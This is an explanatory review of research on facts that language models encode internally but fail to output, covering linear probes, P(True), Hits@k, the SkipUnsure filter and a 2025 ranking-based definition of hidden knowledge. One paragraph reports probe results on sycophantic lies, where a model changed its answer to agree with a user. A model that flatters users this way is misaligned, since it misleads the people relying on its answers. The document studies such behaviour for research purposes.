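# Facts encoded in language model internals that the model fails to generate

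## How a model's knowledge is measured from its outputs and from its internals

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In learning to predict, it picks up many facts, which it stores in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers usually test for these facts with closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from its parameters, without a search engine or supplied documents. A wrong answer does not prove that the model never learned the fact, because its own scores for the possible answers, or the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may still favour the right one.

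In one example from *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer is "Volvo Buses". The model gave that answer a probability near zero and gave "BMW", which makes an engine also called the B58, a probability of 0.761. When the researchers showed the model each answer separately and asked whether it was correct, "Volvo Buses" scored 0.980 and "BMW" scored 0.941. The difference is small, and the wrong answer "BMW Group" also scored 0.980, but the model still rated "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", the answer it would generate.

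### From token probabilities to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a rule then picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. In the bus example, the plain answer "Volvo", which also counts as correct, had a probability of 0.012, so a thousand samples at temperature 1 should contain it about 12 times.

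Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer a, made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed after the model has read the question q and the tokens before it:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Suppose a question asks who wrote a certain novel, and each first name and surname is a single token. In this example, with invented numbers, the model gives "John" a probability of 0.50 and "Anna" 0.40 as the first token. After "John", the probability is spread over many surnames, and the most likely is "Smith" at 0.30. After "Anna", the surname "Berg" has 0.90. The probability of "John Smith" is therefore 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, and that of "Anna Berg" is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "John" at the first step and produces an answer less than half as probable as "Anna Berg". Gekhman and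 colleagues found evidence that greedy decoding can miss a more probable answer even when the answer is only a short name.

The product also favours shorter answers, because each additional token multiplies it by another number below one. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.8 for each token scores 0.512, lower than a one-token answer at 0.6. Researchers therefore often also compute a length-normalised score, the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. The three-token answer then scores higher, at 0.8 compared with 0.6.

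### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers before it produces any probabilities. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, or activation. OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 2 7B, the two models Azaria and Mitchell (2023) studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, each have 32 layers that compute 4,096 numbers per token. The output probabilities come from the last layer's hidden state alone. The model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Earlier layers affect the output only through later layers, so information can be present in a middle layer and have little effect on the answer.

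A probe is a small classifier trained to detect such information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study what a network's intermediate layers contribute. A linear probe for correctness takes a hidden state h, computes a weighted sum w·h + b, and maps it to a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the answer is correct. To train one, researchers run the model over many question-answer pairs, record the hidden state for each pair, and label the pair correct or incorrect by comparing it with the gold answer, the dataset's reference answer. They then adjust w and b until the probe's outputs match the labels as well as possible, leaving the language model unchanged. Usually they train one probe per layer and keep the layer that does best on a development set, which is reserved for such choices.

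A probe has to be tested on facts that were absent from its training set. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise some of its training labels, and if the label for "Volvo Buses" was among them, a correct reading may only show what the probe learned. Azaria and Mitchell tested how much their own classifier, a small neural network, could memorise by randomly shuffling the true and false labels. It still fitted 62.5% of its training statements, compared with 50% for guessing and 86.4% with the real labels. Removing repeated questions is not always enough, because a training example that gives A's spouse as B also answers "Who is B married to?" Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed marriage questions from the training set if their subject appeared as an answer in the test set, and vice versa.

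Researchers commonly report a probe's performance as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one. For example, a probe might give two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three incorrect answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three incorrect scores and the 0.4 is higher than two, so the probe orders five of the six correct-incorrect pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. But accuracy depends on a cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.5 classifies only three of the five answers correctly.

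If the five answers are to different questions, a score can have a good AUC just because it is higher for easy questions than for hard ones, even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within any single question.

A probe's performance also depends on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Mistral-7b-instruct's answers to trivia questions. The probes reached an AUC of 0.71 on the last token of the response and 0.85 on the last token of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

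### Four places to look for a fact

A researcher can look for a fact in the text a model generates, in the probabilities it assigns to candidate answers, in its judgement of a proposed answer, or in its hidden states. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the usual measure of judgement. The model receives a question and a proposed answer, and must choose whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to A. Gekhman and colleagues use a variant that labels the options "correct" and "incorrect" and considers only the tokens for the two letters. If their logits are s_A and s_B, the score is exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)).

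Answer probability and P(True) are both external scores, since they use only the model's output probabilities. A probe's reading is an internal score. For the question about the Volvo B58, Gekhman and colleagues obtained these values:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
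| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | near 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | near 0 | near 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | near 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But its scores are useful only for ranking here, since a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every answer in the table, including the two correct ones.

One reason the measures disagree is that a model generates text one token at a time, and its earlier tokens can leave few true ways to finish a sentence. Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the opening "Pluto is the smallest", and it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. They also point out that a right answer may have more possible wordings than a wrong one, which divides its probability among them. If "NYC", "New York" and "New York City" each have a probability of 0.2 and "Boston"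 has 0.3, "Boston" is the most probable single answer even though the right city has 0.6 in total.

The probability a language model gives a sentence reflects not only whether it is true but also its length and how common its wording is. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" roughly 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", which is longer and less common. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which uses the same model's hidden states to estimate whether a sentence is true, scored the flat-Earth sentence at 0.03 and the other at 0.62.

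A model can fail at judging an answer but not at producing one, or the reverse. It may reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. It may also recognise a name without retrieving anything about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the mechanism for recognising a known entity appeared to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Asking a model a question also doesn't always reveal what its hidden states contain. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7b whether statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, it was right about 54% of the time, barely above chance, while their classifier on the model's 20th layer was right 71% of the time.

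A good probe reading does not guarantee a correct output, because the later layers may not use what the probe detects. Researchers also disagree about whether probes detect knowledge or only something that correlates with correctness.

### Work before 2024

Early tests looked only at outputs. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues gave models sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and defined a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing word. BERT-large, the best model they tried, ranked the right word first for 32% of about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata, and in its top ten for about 60%. They called their scores a lower bound because another wording of the same sentence might do better. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that more varied prompts did raise BERT's results considerably. The test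 could also overstate a model's knowledge. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, cites findings that BERT could guess answers from shallow cues in the wording and that its accuracy dropped steeply when researchers added a negation. Kadavath and colleagues instead had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions in trivia, arithmetic and programming, then computed P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Without examples in the prompt, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With examples, answers that scored above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. They took this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation.

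Truth probes use a model's hidden states to predict whether a statement is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe without any labels. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and looked for a direction in the hidden states that gives the two statements consistent probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Their training objective penalises (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², so that the two add up to one, and min(p⁺, p⁻)², so that they do not both settle at a half. Across five models the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' calibrated outputs. When they put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to hold right answers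 while outputting wrong ones, but most of the ten datasets tested things like the sentiment or topic of a passage and required little recall of facts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also cites later evidence that the direction such a probe finds may not represent knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell tested facts, using 6,084 true and false statements they wrote on six topics. They trained their classifier on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, where it averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself, the best layer gave 64%, or 71% after they tuned the cutoff. The classifier could therefore detect some of the model's false sentences from its hidden states, but this does not show that the model had the true ones. These studies suggested a gap between what models encode and what they output, but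 none defined it or measured it by ranking many plausible answers to the same factual question with internal and external scores. Gekhman and colleagues later based their definition of hidden knowledge on that comparison.

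## Two 2024 studies that found correct answers among a model's own candidates

Two studies from late 2024 found that when a model answered a question wrongly, the right answer was often among its other candidate answers. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the tokens a model ranked just below the one it generated.

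### Probing the tokens of the answer

Orgad and colleagues studied four open-weight models: Mistral-7b, Llama3-8b, and an "instruct" version of each, trained further to follow instructions. Three of their ten datasets mainly test recall of facts: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, and a set of questions they compiled about film casts. The other seven cover arithmetic, common-sense reasoning, the sentiment of film reviews, and questions about a supplied document.

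The models answered in free text, so the answer could be anywhere in the response. The researchers located the "exact answer tokens", the tokens that determine whether the response is correct, by searching the response for the gold answer. If it was missing, they prompted Mistral-7b-instruct to copy out whatever short answer the response contained, and they dropped the question if five attempts produced nothing usable. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last of these tokens, using up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and tested it on up to 10,000 others.

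For comparison, they computed P(True) and several scores from the probabilities and logits of the generated tokens, such as the mean and the minimum. These are the AUC values on TriviaQA for telling right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Best output-based score | Probe on last answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.82 | 0.82 |
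| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 |

For all four models, the best output-based score was a minimum over the exact answer tokens, which reflects the part of the answer where the model's confidence was lowest. Locating the answer tokens improved both this score and the probe. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the minimum logit over the whole response reached only 0.63.

On these trivia questions, the probe beat the output-based scores only in the instruct models. The best output-based score fell from 0.85 in Mistral-7b to 0.75 in its instruct version, while the probe's score hardly changed. The extra training may have made Mistral's output probabilities a worse guide to correctness without removing the information from its hidden states. But the two versions also gave different answers, so the comparison is not exact. On some other tasks, the probe did much better than the output-based scores even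 in a base model. On Winobias, where the model must work out which of two workers a pronoun refers to, the probe reached 0.89 for Mistral-7b, against 0.58 for the best output-based score.

Some of the probe's AUC may come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. For Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe on the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything, already reached an AUC of 0.76.

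### Choosing among 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses per question at temperature 1 and selected the one with the highest probe score. They compared the accuracy of this method with that of using the greedy answer, a random pick from the 30 samples, or the most frequent answer.

They also sorted the questions by the pattern of answers across the 30 samples. A question is consistently right if at least 15 samples are right, and consistently wrong if at least 15 give the same wrong answer. It has competing answers if a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times and their counts differ by no more than five. Two other categories are questions that produce more than ten different answers and questions the model declines to answer at least half the time. A question can fall into more than one category, and together the categories cover 96% of Mistral-7b-instruct's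 errors on TriviaQA.

The accuracies for that model on TriviaQA were as follows:

| Pattern over 30 samples | Greedy | Random sample | Most frequent | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mostly right, some errors | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, right at least once | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Two competing answers | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
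| Over ten different answers, right at least once | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Declines at least half the time | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Using the probe to choose an answer improved accuracy over greedy decoding most on questions with two competing answers, from 0.32 to 0.78. Accuracy rose almost as much, from 0.11 to 0.53, on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe picked "Blaenavon", which is correct. When asked which French Canadian became prime minister of Canada in 1968, the model answered "Jean Chrétien" 21 times and "Pierre Elliott Trudeau" four times, and the probe correctly picked Trudeau.

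Part of the probe's gain on consistently wrong questions comes from how the questions were sorted. Most of the model's samples on these questions were wrong, so any method that follows the samples has to do badly, and the most frequent answer scores zero by definition. On questions that the model mostly gets right, the most frequent answer scored 0.99 and the probe only 0.89. Across all questions, where the sorting has no effect, the probe gained eight points over greedy decoding and four over the most frequent answer.

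The random baseline may also be too low. In the consistently wrong group, a random sample was right 15% of the time, so the right answer made up an average of four or five of the 30 samples. But a probe compares scores, regardless of how often each answer appeared. In the Welsh example, a random sample has a 1 in 30 chance of being right, but a probe that scored the two distinct answers arbitrarily would have a 1 in 2 chance. Whether 0.53 is impressive therefore depends on how many distinct answers these questions had, which Orgad and colleagues do not report. The result for two competing answers is more convincing, because chance is about half whether one picks randomly from the samples or from the distinct answers, and the probe scored 0.78.

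The other models gained less. For the base Mistral-7b, the probe's choice was slightly less accurate overall than greedy decoding (0.62 against 0.63). On consistently wrong questions, the probe's choice scored 0.27 for Mistral-7b, 0.35 for Llama3-8b and 0.43 for Llama3-8b's instruct version, compared with 0.20, 0.18 and 0.22 for a random sample. Over all TriviaQA questions, the probe's choice was more accurate than the most frequent answer only for the two instruct models.

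The effect also appeared in arithmetic. On problems where Mistral-7b-instruct mostly gave the same wrong answer, the probe raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.82. The model had to compute these answers, so the gain is weak evidence about stored facts. It could mean that the hidden states distinguish sound calculations from faulty ones.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring true text, since training rewards a model for predicting likely tokens. They did not test this. They present the probe's choices as a way to diagnose the mismatch, not as a fix for errors.

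### Transfer between tasks

To test whether models have one general signal for truth, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tried them on the others. If there were such a signal, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in arithmetic or common-sense reasoning. They counted a probe as successful even if it reliably scored wrong answers higher, because it could still distinguish them from correct ones.

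Most pairs of datasets scored above 0.5, as earlier studies had also found. But the minimum logit over the answer tokens, which needs no training, did about as well on most of them. Probes beat it mainly when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as when both tested factual recall or both tested common sense. The researchers concluded that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". This does not undermine the TriviaQA results, where the training and test questions came from the same dataset. But although a high reading from a trivia probe is evidence about answers to trivia questions, we can't assume that the probe measures truth in general.

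In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) object that a probe's failure to transfer does not prove that no general signal exists, because a probe trained on one dataset may learn a mixture of general and task-specific features. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others but almost entirely failed (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that the separate probes had missed.

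The general direction may have little to do with what the model outputs. Ying and colleagues also pushed the hidden states along different directions. Domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, but the general direction made performance slightly worse.

Transfer also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero, meaning they scored false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers worked on both the original and negated statements. Orgad and colleagues used the layer and token that worked best for the dataset they were testing on, which may have been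 a poor choice for the dataset they trained on. This could explain some of their failed transfers.

Even on factual questions, a probe may detect something other than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, which it can do even when its answer is false. They found one class of false answers whose hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on this class.

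### Hits@k: correct tokens near the top

Tao and colleagues used no probe. Their measure, Hits@k, counts how often the correct answer is among the k highest-scoring tokens when the model starts its answer:

Hits@k = (questions with a correct token in the top k) / (all questions)

In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives a high probability to Olympia, the right answer. They describe such probabilities as part of the model's internal knowledge, but a probability that the model outputs is an external score.

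The questions came from *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that uses templates to turn database entries into 18,171 questions. Tao and colleagues used the questions about general facts (from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia), films and books. *Head-to-Tail* divides entities by popularity into head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. In DBpedia, the head contains 1.3% of entities and the tail contains 83%.

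Tao and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. These are some of their results on DBpedia, in percent:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Hits@5 | Hits@10 | Hits@50 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, head | 9.8 | 48.3 | 61.3 | 83.4 | 90.5 |
| Llama3-8B, tail | 5.1 | 36.9 | 49.5 | 76.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama3-70B, head | 11.2 | 57.8 | 67.9 | 86.7 | 92.1 |
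| Llama2-70B, head | 16.0 | 25.9 | 34.9 | 59.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, head | 1.2 | 23.3 | 32.9 | 59.8 | 75.3 |

They highlight a rise for Llama3-8B from 17.2% at k = 1 to 57.9% at k = 5, but their detailed results give 48.3% at k = 5 for the head group and less for the other groups. They conclude that models store far more facts than appear in their answers, and that larger models do not necessarily store more than smaller ones.

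That conclusion depends on a hit showing knowledge, which is hard to believe at larger values of k. Qwen2-1.5B answered only 1.2% of the head questions correctly, while Llama2-70B answered 16.0%, yet Qwen2-1.5B had the higher Hits@100. Llama3-8B was about half as accurate on the tail as on the head, but its Hits@100 was almost the same for both. A measure of stored facts should fall more on the tail, because obscure entities appear less often in training data.

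The scores are high partly because a token counts as correct if it shares at least three consecutive characters with the gold answer. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. The gold answer is "Churchill College, Cambridge", so the token "College" would count as a hit whichever college the model was about to name. Similarly, the token "the" would match "Netherlands". The rule may also explain why Hits@1 was 17.2% for Llama3-8B when its accuracy was below 10% even on the head, since the top token can match even if the full answer is wrong.

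### What guessing would give

A correct token in the top k may also be a plausible guess. Tao and colleagues give no chance level and no control condition, though they point out that k is small compared with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Five tokens picked at random from that vocabulary would include a given token 0.004% of the time. But the model's top tokens are not random, and after a question about a capital they will mostly be places, even if the model doesn't encode which place is right.

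A better chance level assumes that the model can identify only the type of answer required. Suppose m answers are equally plausible, each starts with a different token, and those tokens fill the top of the list. The right one is then in the top k with probability k/m, or with certainty once k reaches m. In another of Sun and colleagues' examples, the question is the profession of someone who worked on the film *John Carter*. If ten film professions are plausible, guessing gives 10% at k = 1, 50% at k = 5 and 100% at k = 10. If the answer is a US state, there are about 50 plausible answers, and guessing gives 10% at k = 5 and 100% at k = 50. If it is a country, there are about 200, and guessing gives 2.5% at k = 5 and 50% at k = 100. In the Washington example, a model that can list five cities in the state, including Olympia, scores a hit at k = 5 even if it cannot identify the capital.

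If Llama3-8B knew only the 9.8% of head answers that it got right and guessed the rest, its guesses would have to succeed on about 43% of the remaining questions to reach a Hits@5 of 48.3%. That is the expected rate for five guesses among about 12 equally likely answers. Many questions, such as those that ask for a person's name, have far more than 12 plausible answers, so guessing probably does not explain the whole result at k = 5. But plausible answers are rarely equally likely, and a model that ranks common ones first will succeed more often than k/m when the gold answers are also common. The loose matching rule also adds hits. At k = 50 or 100, guessing could account for most of the score on any question with a limited set of answers.

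Researchers already knew about this problem from earlier tests. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues found that models like BERT did well mainly because biased prompts fitted quirks of the datasets. Dong, Xu and colleagues proposed KaRR, a measure that compares how likely a model is to generate the answer when prompts name the subject and the relation with how likely it is to generate it by chance. Hits@k would benefit from a similar control, such as checking how often the gold answer to one question appears in the top k for another question of the same type.

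### Prompts that permit "unsure"

Tao and colleagues' other result concerns the prompt. They instructed the model to answer in as few words as possible and to say "unsure" if it didn't know. They also gave it two solved examples, the capital of China ("Beijing") and the capital of an invented country ("unsure"). Sun and colleagues had designed their prompt this way to measure knowledge that a model holds with confidence, and they found that permitting "unsure" greatly reduced the number of false answers.

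Prompts that discourage a model from giving low-confidence answers can also reduce the number of correct answers. More than half of Llama3-8B's responses on DBpedia were uninformative, a category that includes "unsure", empty responses and repeated strings. In some of these cases, the second or third most probable token matched the correct answer. In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Tao and colleagues conclude that such prompts suppress correct answers in which the model has low confidence.

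In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, LLaMA-33B answered almost every question, getting 18.2% right and 80.0% wrong. The larger and newer Llama 2 70B got 11.8% right and 34.0% wrong, and gave an "unsure" or empty answer to the remaining 54%. If only right answers were counted, LLaMA-33B would rank as more knowledgeable, but part of the difference may be that it guesses more often. The models also differ in many other ways.

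Tao and colleagues built a filter called SkipUnsure to recover suppressed answers. It goes down the list of tokens from the top and skips any that start with "uns", are empty, have fewer than three characters or are common function words. It then appends the first remaining token to the prompt, and the model continues from there. On DBpedia, this raised Llama3-70B's accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0% on head questions and from 6.0% to 12.7% on tail questions. Llama3-8B improved less on head questions, from 9.8% to 13.6%, and Llama2-70B did not improve on head questions about films.

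Accuracy with the filter is better evidence than Hits@k, because the model gets only one candidate and has to complete it into a full answer. It also gives a much smaller estimate. Llama3-70B had a correct token in its top five for 57.8% of the head questions, but with the filter it answered only 23.0% correctly. For Llama3-8B, the filter gained 3.8 points in a setting where more than half of the responses had been uninformative, so the net gain equaled less than 8% of those responses. Some of that gain may also come from skipping blanks and function words rather than from skipping "unsure".

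Tao and colleagues report how many more answers became right but not how many "unsure" responses became wrong answers. Judging by Llama3-8B's small gain, the wrong answers probably far outnumber the right ones. A model that gives Olympia a probability of 0.3 and says "unsure" has followed its instructions sensibly and shown that its confidence was low. A researcher who marks that response as a missing fact is measuring the model's threshold for answering as well as its knowledge.

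### Candidates and hidden knowledge

In both studies, the right answer was already probable enough to appear in 30 samples or among the top tokens. When none of the 30 samples was right, the probe had no correct answer to choose, so its accuracy was zero regardless of what the hidden states contained. Neither study therefore tested whether a model can encode an answer that it would almost never generate.

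Neither study established that hidden states hold more knowledge than outputs do. Tao and colleagues did not examine hidden states. Orgad and colleagues did, but they did not try using P(True) or the probability of each answer to choose among the 30 samples. The model's own judgement of "Blaenavon" and "Caerleon" might also have favoured the right town, which would mean its outputs contained the knowledge too. The ranking definition of hidden knowledge, introduced in 2025, requires the internal score to beat the best of these external scores on the same set of answers.

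## The 2025 study that reported a 40 percent gap

In March 2025, Gekhman and colleagues at the Technion and Google Research published a formal definition of hidden knowledge and an experiment to measure it. They used a probe and three output-based scores to rank the same candidate answers from three open-weight models. The probe was better than all three scores at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an average relative lead of 40% over the best of them. The meaning of that figure depends on how they scored each question.

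### K, K* and hidden knowledge

The definition starts from a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. A question q asks for the object. Let A be the set of correct answers, including different wordings of the same answer, and W the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method S assigns each answer a number. The model's knowledge on this question, according to S, is the share of correct-wrong pairs that S puts in the right order:

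K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, correct answer) > S(q, wrong answer)) / (|A| × |W|)

K for a fact is this share averaged over all phrasings of the question. Because K depends on S, the same model can have different values of K for its output probabilities and its hidden states.

K resembles AUC, but it only compares answers to the same question, so scoring answers to easy questions higher than answers to hard ones doesn't raise it. Gekhman and colleagues also note that a probe can often classify single answers correctly by detecting that the model is uncertain. Ranking all the candidate answers to one question is harder to do without knowing the right answer.

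A high K doesn't guarantee that the top answer is right. Suppose a question has two correct wordings and three wrong answers, which makes six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. One model ranks the answers right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right, which puts three pairs in the correct order. A second model ranks them wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, which puts four in the correct order. The second model has the higher K even though its first choice is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues accept this because people also use models to check answers, which requires recognising every correct wording.

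The study's stricter measure, K*, equals 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. If a question has one correct answer and 100 wrong ones, a score that ranks the correct answer second has a K of 0.99 and a K* of 0. The average K* over many questions is the share of facts that the model knows perfectly according to that score.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score T satisfies

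average K(T) > max over all external scores S of average K(S) + Δ

where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences. The maximum covers every possible function of the model's output probabilities, so an internal score that beats one particular external score does not meet the definition.

The full definition also requires a score to rank every plausible answer above every implausible string, such as "Hello" in reply to a question about a capital. Gekhman and colleagues left this requirement out of the main definition because they expected any reasonable score to meet it.

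### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

The question about the Volvo B58 had two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones: "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". That makes eight pairs. For each score, the table lists the wrong answers that each correct answer outranked:

| Score | "Volvo" outranks | "Volvo Buses" outranks | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | BMW Group, BMW engines, Stellantis | none | 3/8 |
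| Length-normalised probability | BMW engines, Stellantis | none | 2/8 |
| P(True) | BMW engines, Stellantis | BMW, BMW engines, Stellantis | 5/8 |
| Probe | all four | all four | 8/8 |

Length normalisation made the ranking slightly worse by raising "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. This tie counts as a failure because the definition requires the correct answer to score higher. AUC normally gives half credit for a tie, which would have made P(True)'s result 5.5/8.

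The probe is the only score with a K* of 1, but one of its pairs was close, with 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". K does not measure the size of such differences.

The example also shows why the choice of candidates matters. "BMW" was on the list because Gemma generated it. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have ranked them correctly and there would have been no gap.

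### Questions, candidates and the judge

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts. Gekhman and colleagues sorted its 24 relations by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether it has one clear level of detail. A capital is easier to guess than a spouse, and the answer to a question about a location could correctly be a city, a state or a country. Five relations met both criteria. The researchers dropped "child" because it overlaps with "spouse", and used "spouse", "manufacturer", "record label" and "author". Choosing relations with hard-to-guess answers removes much of the guessing problem that affects Hits@k.

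They also removed questions that were duplicates, had more than one gold answer, or contained the gold answer. The test sets had 1,770 questions for Llama-3-8B, 1,683 for Mistral-7B and 1,735 for Gemma-2-9B, all instruct versions. With greedy decoding, the models answered only 21.2% of the questions correctly.

The researchers took the candidate answers from the model itself, because it is impossible to list every plausible spouse and names picked at random would mostly be easy to reject. For each question they generated one greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. If the gold answer was not among them, which happened for 64% of questions, they added it. They discarded the roughly 8% of questions where every sampled answer was correct, since these offered no pairs to compare. Each distinct answer counts once in K, however often the model generated it. Their counts work out to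 more than 200 distinct answers per spouse question.

Another model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, judged which candidates matched the gold answer. The researchers chose it because it was larger than the models under test and came from a different family. They prompted it to first check that the gold answer was the right type of thing, then check the same for the candidate, compare the two, and double-check. If the judge reported an error on any candidate, they removed the whole question.

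To test the judge, the researchers labelled 1,080 answers by hand, half of which it had accepted and half rejected. They estimated that the share of accepted answers that were correct ranged from 91% for manufacturers to 100% for record labels. They found no wrongly rejected answers. Accepting only candidates identical to the gold answer would have found just 19% to 40% of the correct ones.

The evidence that the judge rejected almost no correct answers is weaker than it looks, because it rejected so many answers overall. If a check of 540 rejected answers finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 0.5%. At that rate, more than 1,500 of the 311,324 rejected answers to spouse questions would be correct, compared with about 3,600 labelled as correct. Such errors count against any scoring method that ranks the mislabelled answers highly, so they don't obviously favour the probe.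 But a single error can change a K* of 1 to 0, which is why Gekhman and colleagues treat K as their main measure.

### Why the probe trained on questions the model could answer

The probe was linear and took as input the hidden state that the model computes after a question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues wanted it to distinguish between different answers to the same question, and they saw risks in both usual ways of building a training set.

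To train a probe, some researchers pair each gold answer with an invented wrong one. The model usually assigns the invented answer a low probability, so the probe may learn to detect likelihood instead of correctness. Others, including Orgad and colleagues, label answers that the model generated. Most of the correct ones come from questions the model knows the answer to, and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe trained on these may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question. It would then give all candidate answers to that question similar scores and rank them poorly.

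Gekhman and colleagues instead trained their probe on questions the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, assuming that it probably knew those facts. The greedy answer was the correct example. For a wrong example, they sampled 200 more answers to the same question at temperature 2, which makes mistakes more likely, and picked a wrong one at random. They trained a single probe for each model on all four relations, using 500 questions per relation, or 2,000 in total. Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance. They did not test whether the usual training sets would have done worse, since one successful internal score is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists.

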